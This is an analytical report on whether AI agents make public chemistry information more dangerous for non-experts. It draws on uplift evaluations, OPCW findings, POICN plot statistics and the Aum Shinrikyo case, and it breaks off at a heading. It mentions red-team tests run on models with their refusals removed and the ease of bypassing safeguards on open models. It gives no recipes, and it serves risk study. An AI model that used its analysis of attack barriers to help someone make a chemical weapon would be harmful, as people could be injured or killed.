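# Do AI agents make publicly available chemistry information more dangerous in the hands of non-experts?

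## The question and its terms

Chemists have published a lot of work that someone could misuse. People who study that risk disagree about whether an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a job over many steps, makes this public material more dangerous in untrained hands. One side says it does, because the agent does the finding, sorting and planning that used to require an expert. The other side says that experts have had the information all along, and that a lack of information was never the main obstacle for anyone else.

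The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The OPCW asked a group of 15 scientists and industry experts to spend 2025 studying what AI means for the treaty. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group wrote that making highly toxic chemicals illicitly has historically required long practical experience as well as materials, equipment and supply chains, and that AI planning tools can now lower some of the technical barriers. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study funded by a US defence agency, Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons specialists. They concluded that AI has so far brought gradual change and that the main barriers remain.

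In both accounts, AI helps somewhat. How much it helps, whom it helps, and with which part of the work still need to be measured.

### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with what the same person could do without it. EBRC (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, used nearly the same definition when it urged the US government to make uplift a priority in testing chemical and biological models. As a formula, for a task that a person either completes or doesn't:

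uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success without it)

If beginners with a cookbook bake a decent loaf of bread three times in ten, and beginners with the same cookbook and an AI system do so five times in ten, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

The cookbook in that example is the baseline, meaning the tools a person is assumed to have without the system under test. A different baseline gives a different uplift for the same AI system. If beginners with no cookbook manage one loaf in ten, and those with only the AI system still manage five, the uplift rises to 40 points. If the comparison group has last year's chatbot and already manages four in ten, the uplift falls to 10 points. An uplift figure therefore means little without its baseline. For a dispute about public information, the baseline has to include at least a search engine, because a group without one would lack access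 to the information that both sides agree is already available.

EBRC also wanted testers to measure uplift with and without safeguards (the refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help). Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer gets, and removing them shows what the model could do for a user who got past them.

Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" for what AI does for novices and "raising the ceiling" for what it does for people who are already skilled or well funded. For example, an oven that lets a master baker attempt a harder pastry raises the ceiling but may not help someone who can't yet make dough. AI can do either without the other, so a result about professional chemists does not settle much about amateurs.

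In this report, a non-expert is a person without professional training in the relevant chemistry. The term covers people with very different levels of practical experience. Someone who has never opened a bonnet and someone who has rebuilt a motorcycle in the garage are both not car mechanics, but a repair manual will help the second person far more. Studies define non-experts differently, so each result applies to the people that study recruited and only loosely to non-experts in general.

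Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what already exists from other sources. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) built a framework around this idea for models whose parameters anyone can download and run. The framework compares these models with alternatives that include older technologies and closed models. An analyst using it first sets out the existing risk and defences, then looks for evidence of additional risk. For example, if a hundred videos already show how to change brake pads, one more will hardly alter the number of badly fitted brakes in a town, however clear its instructions are.

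Uplift describes a person's performance at a task. Marginal risk is the added risk to the world, so it also depends on how many people try, how determined they are, and what obstacles they face. Bajema and Zarka argue that much of the writing on AI and biological weapons covers what people could do but not who would want to do it. A large uplift adds almost no risk if nobody attempts the task, while a small one could matter a good deal if many people were trying and narrowly failing.

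### Tacit knowledge and dual-use

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into written instructions. A recipe can tell a beginner to knead the dough until it is ready, but recognizing when it is ready, on a damp day with a different flour, takes practice. Chemistry involves a lot of tacit knowledge. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong by a researcher with a recent chemistry doctorate, gives laboratory examples such as working around a cracked piece of glassware, slowing the pipette because the test tube is unusually narrow, and having a hunch about what a spot in the wrong place on a test plate means. The chemist doubts that anybody could write all this down, or would bother.

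It is less clear whether tacit knowledge will stay out of AI's reach. The same chemist suggests that models that take in images and other data as well as text might capture part of it, since much of bench skill is noticing that something looks wrong. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can suggest troubleshooting steps but hold that it cannot supply dexterity or improvisation. These are judgements, and the way to test them is to have novices attempt laboratory tasks and count how many they complete.

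Dual-use means usable for both legitimate and harmful ends. A car jack, for example, can be used to change a tyre or to steal the wheels. Most of chemistry is dual-use, including the equipment and the textbooks, so the problem can't be solved by restricting access to only the dangerous part.

### A search engine, a chatbot and an agent

A harmless task can illustrate the difference between an agent and older tools. A parent wants to make an indicator (a dye that changes colour with acidity) from red cabbage and use it to rank six kitchen liquids by acidity.

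With a search engine, the parent types a query and gets a page of links. The recipes give different amounts of water, and two of the colour charts contradict each other. The pages contain all the information, but the parent has to notice the contradictions, choose between the sources, and put it all together.

A chatbot does some of the joining. When asked for a method, it merges the recipes into one and adapts it to the pans in the house. If the dye comes out pale, the parent can describe the problem and get a list of likely causes, but must first notice that it is pale, realise that this matters, and think to ask. The chatbot may also be confidently wrong. Bajema and Zarka point out that publicly available models often produce plausible falsehoods, and that spotting them takes knowledge of the subject. A lemon provides a quick check for cabbage dye, but a beginner may have no such check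 in less familiar chemistry.

The parent gives an agent the goal once. The agent searches, compares the recipes, picks one, writes a shopping list and, if it has permission, places the order. It asks for a photograph of each cup, reads the colours, finds that one result does not fit the others, and requests a repeat before it returns the ranking. The OPCW's group described this as a shift from separate decision-support tools towards integrated workflows. The group wrote that an agent can pursue a broad objective for long periods and explore several strategies in parallel, with very little guidance from the user.

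An agent that works only through a computer can't do the physical work of an experiment, so the user's practical skills matter as much as before. Cloud laboratories are a partial exception, because their machines carry out experiments that customers submit over the internet. The OPCW's group cites a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories, and judges that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings.

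The facts about red cabbage are the same in all three cases, but each successive tool leaves the user with fewer decisions to make, and fewer that they must know to make. This is the main argument that agents add risk. The main reply is that the user must still do the physical work, such as chopping the cabbage.

In practice, these categories overlap. Search engines now show AI-written answers above the links, and chatbots run searches. A comparison group with "internet access" may therefore be using some AI too, which would make the measured uplift smaller than it would be against the search engines of a few years ago.

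### What the law counts as a chemical weapon

One might expect the Convention to ban a list of substances. It does have lists, called schedules, but they exist to guide declarations and inspections and do not mark the limits of the ban. Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, works from purpose. It first defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, wherever it comes from and however someone made it. All such chemicals, and the precursors that go into making them, are chemical weapons unless two conditions hold:

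- the holder intends them for a purpose that the Convention does not prohibit;
- their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

Chemical weapons also include munitions and devices designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment designed specifically for use with them.

The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work, as well as for protection against toxic chemicals, military purposes that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, the treaty defines what is allowed and treats the rest as forbidden, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. It does not define a "chemical weapons purpose".

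Under this rule, the same drum of liquid can be a factory's raw material or a weapon, depending on what its holder intends to do with it. Inspectors can check the quantity condition, since a stock far larger than the stated purpose requires is hard to explain. The rule is harder for AI developers to apply. A filter that matches the names of substances cannot apply the general purpose criterion, because a name doesn't show what the substance is for, and a student, a safety officer and a poisoner may all type the same question into a chatbot.

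### Why chemistry is not a branch of biology

AI developers and evaluators often group chemical and biological weapons together as "chem-bio". One reason is that chemistry and biology share laboratory methods. Another is that toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention.

The main difference between chemicals and pathogens is that chemicals do not reproduce. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission, without anyone making more of the pathogen. A chemical becomes more dilute as it spreads through air or water, and the amount released limits the harm it can do. That limit can still be high, because some chemicals act at very small doses.

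This changes what an AI system's help would have to achieve. The fear in biology is that one small-scale success could be enough, whereas more harm in chemistry generally takes more material. Making a larger amount after a first success in a flask is a separate problem, with its own equipment and ways of failing. The OPCW's group lists scale-up, troubleshooting and optimisation among the activities through which chemists acquire their tacit knowledge. A test that only checks whether a model can answer questions about a toxic substance does not cover most of this work.

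*It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist, argues that if the people who design chem-bio evaluations come mostly from biology, their datasets will consist mostly of pathogens, their frameworks will prioritise transmission, and they will miss failures specific to chemistry. The essay is sceptical of tests that quiz a model on each of, say, 500 dangerous chemicals. It favours testing directly whether a model can plan work, find out why it failed and make it run at a larger scale, because these abilities are very different from knowing that a compound is toxic.

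*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an unsigned 2026 newsletter essay, makes the related complaint that OpenAI treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for its high-risk thresholds, so chemical ability could rise without triggering them. The essay names several chemical tests but objects that they all check what a model knows or refuses. It most wants tests of whether AI can help analysts detect a weapons programme. It is a weaker source than the first essay. It credits the OPCW's report with recognising that biological tests are a poor substitute for chemical ones, but the commentary it cites for this dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out, and the report's own chapter on synthesis and misuse makes no such point.

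A reader of the LessWrong essay replied that it makes sense for biology to come first, because a biological attack could become a global pandemic with an extremely high death rate, and the reader knew of no chemical weapon that could do comparable damage. The chemist conceded the difference in scale but answered that the argument does not depend on chemistry matching a pandemic. Chemistry has its own capabilities and failures, the chemist said, and somebody should understand them independently.

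The chemist seems to have the stronger argument, though on a narrower point than the essay's title suggests. The threat of pandemics is a good reason to spend more on biological tests, but it doesn't make the scores on those tests evidence about chemistry. Chemical risk could still be small, even if it is under-measured. Bajema and Zarka also warn that the attention going to biology may leave chemical risks underexplored, but the specialists they consulted expected AI to bring chemical weapons only "incremental gains".

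## The case that agents make public chemistry riskier, and the reply that experts already have it

Both sides accept that the information is already public. They disagree about what has kept most people from using it, so they also disagree about what changes when an agent does some of the work.

### The case for added risk

The case runs in four steps:

1. Published information is not the same as usable information.
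2. Making it usable takes work: finding it, judging between sources that conflict, putting the steps in order, adapting them to the circumstances, correcting errors, and persisting until the job is done.
3. An agent can do part of that work.
4. So more people could act on the same information.

Most people would accept the first premise outside chemistry. Plans for a wooden canoe are free online, but few of the people who download them end up with a usable canoe. Chemistry poses a further difficulty because published accounts leave things out. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI models that can take on many kinds of task, describes "hidden variables" that affect an experiment but that chemists rarely control or record. One example is the seasonal change in a laboratory's conditions, which chemists mention only privately,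 if at all.

An agent can collect chemistry information that is hard to use because it is spread over many papers, but it can only guess at information that nobody wrote down. The case that agents add risk is therefore much stronger where information is scattered than where it is missing.

Making cabbage dye already involves some of the work in the second premise, such as choosing between recipes that disagree. Building a canoe involves more, because the builder has to work out which parts must dry first, adjust the measurements to fit the timber the local yard sells, notice that the hull is twisting, and keep going through a wet spring.

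Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, treat this kind of work as central to the problem. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They worry that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, compares the change to "vibe coding", in which people who can't program get a working app by describing it to an AI model. He writes that the information is often online already, but people lack a way to get from having it to acting on it. Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI systems for safety, so he has a professional interest in the problem.

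Developers design agents to do much of this work. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, describes chemistry agents that split a goal into smaller tasks, use tools such as search engines, check their own output and remember earlier steps. Splitting up the goal handles the ordering, self-checking handles some of the error correction, and memory makes it easier to resume a long project after a setback.

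Researchers who want chemists to use these tools describe the same effect as a benefit. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* says that agents largely remove the barriers of learning and programming, so chemistry courses could include more statistics and data analysis. The 2025 paper cites surveys in which users reported that their coding had improved. Self-reports are weak evidence of skill, and programming is a very different skill from bench chemistry. Still, if agents help honest beginners a great deal, they probably give dishonest ones some help too.

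A model can also give users information they wouldn't have thought to ask for. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot on biological weapons. Relman said in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A beginner would overlook more questions than an expert like Relman, but would also be less able to judge the answers.

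The fourth step is to conclude that more people could therefore cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, makes this claim about both chemical and biological weapons. It says AI systems can reduce the expertise needed by combining and interpreting what is already online and by tailoring advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from tests with beginners, but only for biology and only for tasks that people do on a computer.

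The fourth step follows from the third only if the desk work was what stopped at least some people, an assumption the list leaves out. If something else would have stopped them anyway, the agent only gets them a little further before they fail. Most of the counterarguments attack this assumption.

In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Ash Jogalekar (2025) argued that AI makes the misuse of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". He accepts that easier design may not lead to a spread of amateur laboratories causing mass casualties, but he worries that even a small rise in successful attacks could seriously disrupt a country's politics. He doesn't estimate the size of that rise, so the article is better read as a claim that the risk is rising than as a measurement of it.

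### Experts already have access

The most common reply also has a simple structure:

1. Experts can already get the information.
2. Misusing it takes expertise.
3. So the people who could misuse an AI system's help don't need it.

*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), a paper about a chemistry model, argues in its ethics discussion that people expert enough to misuse the model's help would, in many cases, already have the knowledge from traditional sources. The model's knowledge comes largely from literature, patents and databases, and the model mostly organises that knowledge without creating new capabilities.

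The reply's second premise is flawed because it treats the expertise a person must bring as fixed. If an agent supplies some of that expertise, the person needs less, and some people who previously knew too little may now know enough. They may still fail for other reasons. But the reply depends on the assumption that agents can't substitute for expertise, which is the point in dispute.

Counting existing experts doesn't settle the question either, because the case for added risk concerns how many more people become capable. If 1,000 people in a region can already build a canoe from plans, agents could add ten more builders or ten thousand.

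Gupta and colleagues left experts out of their study, reasoning that people above the study's skill ceiling could already plan an attack and that including them would mix existing ability with the effect of the model. They also left out people with no relevant training, except in the nuclear part of the study, because in their view such people can't turn instructions into action and face barriers that compound at every stage, from reading chemical names to working at a bench. For the chemical part, they recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a major or minor in one. On this view, the dispute is about people with some relevant training but not expertise, a much narrower group than "anyone with an internet connection".

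A better version of the expert argument concerns intent. If a great many people can do something and hardly any of them do, lack of ability isn't what stops them, and adding more capable people may change little. This is close to Bajema and Zarka's complaint that writers on the subject neglect who would want to carry out an attack. The argument is strong, but one possible answer is that the newly capable may not resemble the people who were capable before. A trained chemist has spent years among colleagues and has a career to lose, while a person working alone with an agent may have neither. How much this matters is an empirical question that the number of chemists in the world can't settle.

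Experts may also gain more than the reply implies, because an agent can help them work quickly through information they already have. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the chats that scientists had shared with The New York Times, thought that some of them could help skilled biologists refine their plans. In the article that The Star reprinted, virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could manage work as intricate as taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch, but he was concerned about AI in experienced hands. In its treatment of chemical risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) singles out both novices and highly skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes who benefits more as a matter of open debate.

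### The developers' answer: public, and not enough to act on

The same newspaper article, from April 2026, includes the AI companies' reply. Scientists had given The New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological weapons. According to The Star's reprint, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said these chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biology experts had reviewed its chats, which came from an earlier model, and found the information publicly available and not harmful. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text is enormously different from what a person would need to act. The companies were not discussing chemistry, but developers could make the same reply about it.

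The reply is that the information was already public and that the model's output was not enough to act on. The first claim doesn't answer the case for added risk, which starts from the premise that the information is public. The second is a proper objection because, if it is true, the model did little of the work between finding the information and using it.

The second claim is hard for outsiders to check because the companies were judging their own products and the newspaper withheld specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. Some of the scientists disagreed with the companies. One, who asked for anonymity, said a long answer from Google's Deep Research tool contained mistakes but could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

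"Not enough" also differs from a measure of uplift, because it means only that an answer is insufficient by itself. An insufficient answer may give a large uplift or none. A recipe with a missing step won't produce a cake, but it may save an experienced cook an afternoon, or leave a beginner just as stuck as before.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), describes tests of whether the models could help someone make chemical and other weapons. The testers assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home who asks the model how to make a weapon, and they used versions of the model with its refusals removed. The outputs looked realistic, but none added anything to what is on the web, and none contained enough information on its own to assemble a weapon at home. This is useful evidence about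 the content of a model's answers, but weaker evidence about an agent that stays with a user through a long job, because such an agent also helps by planning and correcting the work.

Other developers use a different comparison. Reflection rates the chemical-weapons risk of its open-weight model, Beam, as "Limited", which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines as no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether one more release matters, but poor for deciding whether AI has made public chemistry riskier. If each developer compares its model with the last few released, every model can pass even as models in general give more and more help.

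### Materials, equipment and handling

The best-supported objection is that agents may do the desk work well, but desk work was never the main obstacle to misuse. Alampara and colleagues name three limits on misuse: specialised laboratory equipment, chemicals that are regulated or scarce, and, "most critically", tacit knowledge. They report that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about biology when it tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, finding that information was widely accessible without AI and that laboratory access and expertise were the tighter limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much the same view to some experts, who point to equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of complex procedures.

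The argument treats the task as one in which every part has to succeed, so one remaining obstacle can cancel a gain made anywhere else. Better plans, for example, do not help a canoe builder who has no timber.

The firmer the obstacle, the more of the gain it cancels. Suppose a job requires a workable plan and the means to carry it out. One beginner in 10 can produce the plan, and 1 in 100 of those can carry it out, so 1 beginner in 1,000 succeeds. If an agent raises the planning figure to 6 in 10 and changes nothing else, 6 in 1,000 succeed. The gain of 50 percentage points in planning raises overall success by half a point, and it would have no effect on overall success if nobody could carry out the plan.

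Both sides can cite that example, since nearly everyone still fails but there are six times as many successes as before. Which figure matters more depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do. The example also shows that "other obstacles remain" is too vague to settle the question. An obstacle that stops everyone makes the agent's help irrelevant, but one that stops 99 people in 100 leaves the relative increase unchanged.

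The example also assumes that a better plan is no easier to carry out. Jogalekar disagrees, arguing that knowledge can sometimes weaken a physical barrier. He writes that the boundary between knowledge and physical access can therefore be "porous", although people often suppose that physical access is the true barrier to chemical weapons. If he is right, an agent that improves a plan may also make it easier to carry out. His argument supports this possibility but doesn't show how large the effect would be, since he reports no case in which a person with little training got past a physical barrier this way.

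Alampara and colleagues themselves warn that general-purpose models may not create new risks but can amplify existing ones. Even a small reduction in technical barriers, they say, could make a model a "force multiplier" for malicious people. They also cite a red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) as proof that physical checks can fail. They conclude that controlling the supply of chemicals becomes more important as barriers to knowledge fall. That follows whichever side is right about the size of the risk, because the other barriers matter more when one weakens.

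Regulators can restrict equipment and materials. Tacit knowledge is a more disputed barrier. In biology, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. Past chemical plots are a better guide to its strength than general argument.

### Wrong answers

Another objection is that models make confident errors that a beginner may fail to spot. Alampara and colleagues warn of models that invent reactions or falsify safety procedures. They also cite an analysis of more than 570,000 conversations that university users had with Anthropic's Claude, in which many users lacked the expertise to judge the output critically. A malicious novice who trusted a confident error could waste months or be injured.

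It could mean the same for an innocent user. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review of AI in laboratory synthesis, lists overconfident misinformation given to non-expert users among the dangers of chemical AI. Errors that hinder misuse also mislead students, so nobody would choose to keep them, and developers are working to remove them.

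The objection is strongest for long procedures. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the whole procedure succeeds only 36% of the time. But this protection shrinks quickly as models improve, since at 99% per step the success rate is 82%. It also shrinks if an agent can detect its own mistakes, although the agent may still depend on the user to report what is in the flask.

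The errors novices make with a model should also be compared with those they would make without one, for example when using a search engine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices who deferred more to the model's output tended to do better on its benchmarks. This finding may not carry over to a laboratory, because benchmark questions have known answers and a wrong answer only lowers a score. But it does weaken the general claim that novices are bound to go wrong by trusting a model.

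Wrong answers therefore limit what agents add, but that limit may not last. A developer whose safety argument relies on agents' errors has to measure the error rate again for each new model.

### Patience

The last objection is that many people say they want to do harm, but few put in months of dull, frustrating work. If impatience is what stops them, information hardly matters.

Klempner accepts the observation but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort of advancing a plot doubles, and that every failure adds effort. An AI system that explains a failure might keep some of them from dropping out. He gives no source for the halving rule, so it can only serve as an illustration.

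Even if Klempner's rule is right, the strength of the patience argument depends on how much of the effort is desk work and how much is materials and handling. Suppose an agent halves the desk work. If desk work is a fifth of the total effort, the total falls by 10%, and under the rule about 11% more people finish the job. If desk work is four-fifths of the effort, the total falls by 40%, and about 67% more people finish.

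The same rule is some support for safeguards. Klempner reasons that finding an open-weight model and learning to bypass its restrictions may be enough to double the effort of an attack. Safeguards might therefore deter less determined people, even if someone more determined could defeat them.

This is the easiest of the four objections for opponents to use as an argument for their own side. If people give up because the work is tedious, a tool that removes tedium is likely to help them in particular. The objection holds only if most of the tedium is in the physical work.

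### What evidence could check

The two sides make different predictions, and some of them are testable, but testing them will take more than one study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that no single uplift study can answer every question about a given threat.

The most informative studies would follow the same people from planning to practical work. If an agent improved their plans but did not increase the number who finished a harmless laboratory task, that would support the view that other obstacles hold them back. If both improved, the claim that information and planning were never obstacles would be much harder to defend.

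| Evidence | Prediction if agents add substantial risk | Prediction if other obstacles dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone on harmless chemistry | They complete long tasks and repair most of their own errors | They stall, or need an expert to spot the errors |
| Non-experts planning with an agent or with only a search engine | The agent group produces clearly better plans, including for the practical stages | The plans are about equally good, or differ only in presentation |
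| Novices doing harmless laboratory work | More of the agent group finish | Both groups finish at about the same rate |
| Comparison of novices with trained chemists | Novices close much of the gap | The gap stays, or trained chemists gain more |
| Persistence after a first failure | More of the agent group try again and recover | Both groups give up at about the same rate |
| Reported cases of misuse | People with little training get further than they used to | They fail at the same physical stages as before |

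## Past chemical plots and what limited them

If information was never the main obstacle, past plots should show what was. The fullest public record of them is POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors), a database built by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Non-state actors are groups and individuals who act independently of any government.

### How often plots led to harm

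Gupta and colleagues needed base rates, meaning how often plots of a given kind have succeeded in the past, to set a bar for their planning experiment. Gupta and colleagues took these figures from POICN:

| Type of plot | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Led to use | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
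| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Casualties here include injured people as well as the dead.

Chemical plotters reached the point of use about twice as often as biological ones, but only about one chemical use in 19 caused 100 or more casualties. If an agent had carried all 387 plots to the point of use without changing that rate, there would have been about 20 attacks on that scale instead of 11. The true figure could be lower if the plots that stopped early were weaker than the rest, or higher if they were more ambitious and so easier to catch. But on these numbers, plotters had more difficulty causing mass casualties with a chemical than reaching the point of using one.

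That reading assumes the attackers wanted mass casualties, and many may not have. Someone who set out to frighten people out of a building and succeeded counts the same as someone who tried to kill hundreds and failed. The 55% average also combines movements with very different rates. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's newer version of the database, in which all 22 events linked to anti-abortion activists were attacks, compared with 70 of 199 linked to Islamists and 2 of 22 linked to the far right. These figures cover all CBRN events, more than three-quarters of which involved chemicals.

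The 3% also rests on a count of only eleven. Even if the plots were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5%. The real uncertainty is wider because a few groups account for much of the record.

### What the counts leave out

START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". Gupta and colleagues excluded the vaguest proto-plots, such as a case where the only sign of a plan was a laptop holding information about pathogens. They also excluded cases where someone had a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten people with it. Both exclusions are sensible, but they raise the share of plots that led to use.

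It isn't clear which version of the data Gupta and colleagues used. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced the database in *Pick Your POICN* with 517 events of all kinds, but the three rows in the table add up to 518 even after the exclusions. Gupta and colleagues may have used a later version or counted some events under more than one heading. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the data, since Ackerman also co-wrote the Amazon paper.

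Unrecorded plots are a bigger problem, because START's researchers work only from public sources, and newspapers rarely report plots that are abandoned. Nobody knows how many plots go unrecorded, but if for every recorded chemical plot there was another that was abandoned and never reported, the share leading to use would fall from 55% to 28%, and the share causing 100 or more casualties would fall to 1.4%.

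Reporting also varies by country. The United States accounts for 21% of the events in Binder's version and 35% of the people in START's companion list of perpetrators. Binder thinks the second figure is that high mainly because American courts are relatively open. China accounts for 24 events, 22 of them from 1998, when the government reported a series by one group.

Purely criminal cases, which matter for a question about non-experts, are missing too. START has begun a separate database for them, with 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Those events caused at least 3,180 injuries and 64 deaths. The ideological database has more than eight times as many events but fewer than twice as many injuries, at least 5,845 over 35 years. Binder adds that in some of the criminal cases with many casualties, the casualties were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference.

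Even the injury totals differ between sources. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted in Lawfare, put injuries from the 1995 Tokyo subway attack at 6,252, more than Binder's total for the whole ideological database. The gap may be because Binder counts only injuries from the agent itself.

### How much skill the plotters had

Binder concludes that non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The evidence is thin, because START has education data for only 148 of the 541 people on its list of perpetrators. Of those 148, 54 had some postgraduate study, but newspapers may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one, so the 148 may be better educated than the rest.

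Twelve people on the list acted alone and killed at least five victims each, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and Binder found evidence of advanced education for only one. These cases count against the expert argument's second premise, that misuse takes expertise. They also give little support to the case for added risk, since these people killed without the help of an AI agent.

Formal groups account for 64% of events in the ideological database and individuals for 14%. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks (43%) took place during an active insurgency, where a group may have territory, money and time. A base rate drawn largely from such groups may be of little use for estimating the risk from a lone amateur.

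Plotters also change their minds. Binder identifies 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In 2017, a cell in Sydney switched from a chemical plan to a bomb, failed with the bomb, and returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped. A controller in Syria was directing the cell, which makes it one of the closer historical parallels to beginners with an adviser on call. The controller seems to have helped them persist, as Klempner would expect, but they did not succeed.

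### Aum Shinrikyo

Few plotters have had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own facilities. A chemist with a master's degree led its work on sarin, a nerve agent.

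Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). They still fell far short of what the cult wanted. Its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody.

*Aum Shinrikyo* by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) is the most detailed study of how this happened. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research, and his team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Much of what these leaders described was bad management, though their accounts may be incomplete or self-serving because they were describing their own crimes more than 15 years later.

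Asahara's senior followers ran the weapons work themselves and even drove the trucks. They also exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please him, Global Security Newswire reported. Bleek describes short attention spans and an interest in science fiction, and says members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. The man in charge of the biological work had trained as a virologist but was trying to grow bacteria.

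Aum's fear of the police disrupted its weapons programmes even when the police did not know about them. In 1990 officers arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team called the police effort "remarkably lax", yet found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times. According to Ignatius, police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas.

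Aum is good evidence that money, buildings and a trained chemist are not enough. It is weaker evidence about a person working alone with an AI agent, who would have no leader to please, no rivals and fewer people to keep quiet. But that person would also lack Aum's workforce and wealth.

The case also doesn't rule out that an agent would have made a difference to a group like Aum. Bleek thinks the cult's biological efforts failed as much because of its bungling as because the task was difficult, and warns that a later group may be less inept. Agents are built to plan and check work, which Aum did badly. But the same people would have directed the agent, and because they preferred good news, they might have ignored the problems it found.

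### The Norwegian case

Brent and McKelvey argue against treating tacit knowledge as a barrier, partly by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to carry out complex syntheses and build an explosive. He had no organization like Aum supporting him, so he should have failed if tacit knowledge passes only from person to person.

They draw on this case, and on past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, to list the elements that make a technical project succeed, and they argue that language models can put these elements into words. They then held long dialogues about a virology task with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. But the dialogues tested what the models could explain, and nobody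 had to carry out the work.

The Norwegian case refutes the strongest claim about tacit knowledge, that nobody can do difficult chemistry without hands-on teaching. But it can't show how often self-taught people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey picked the case for its outcome. People who tried the same thing and gave up are mostly missing from the record, for the same reason that quietly abandoned plots are missing from POICN.

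The case also supports the other side of the argument, because the man succeeded before capable chatbots existed, using what he could find and read. If written guidance was enough for him, an agent would only have saved someone like him time. The question of uplift is therefore about people who had the same guidance and failed.

His weapon was an explosive, which does its harm where it goes off, whereas a toxic chemical has to reach people in a harmful form and may injure the person handling it first. His manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium he wrote about or the ability to spread it. He may never have seriously tried, so this doesn't prove there was a barrier, but it is a reason not to assume his success with explosives would extend to other kinds of weapon.

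### The scholars of tacit knowledge

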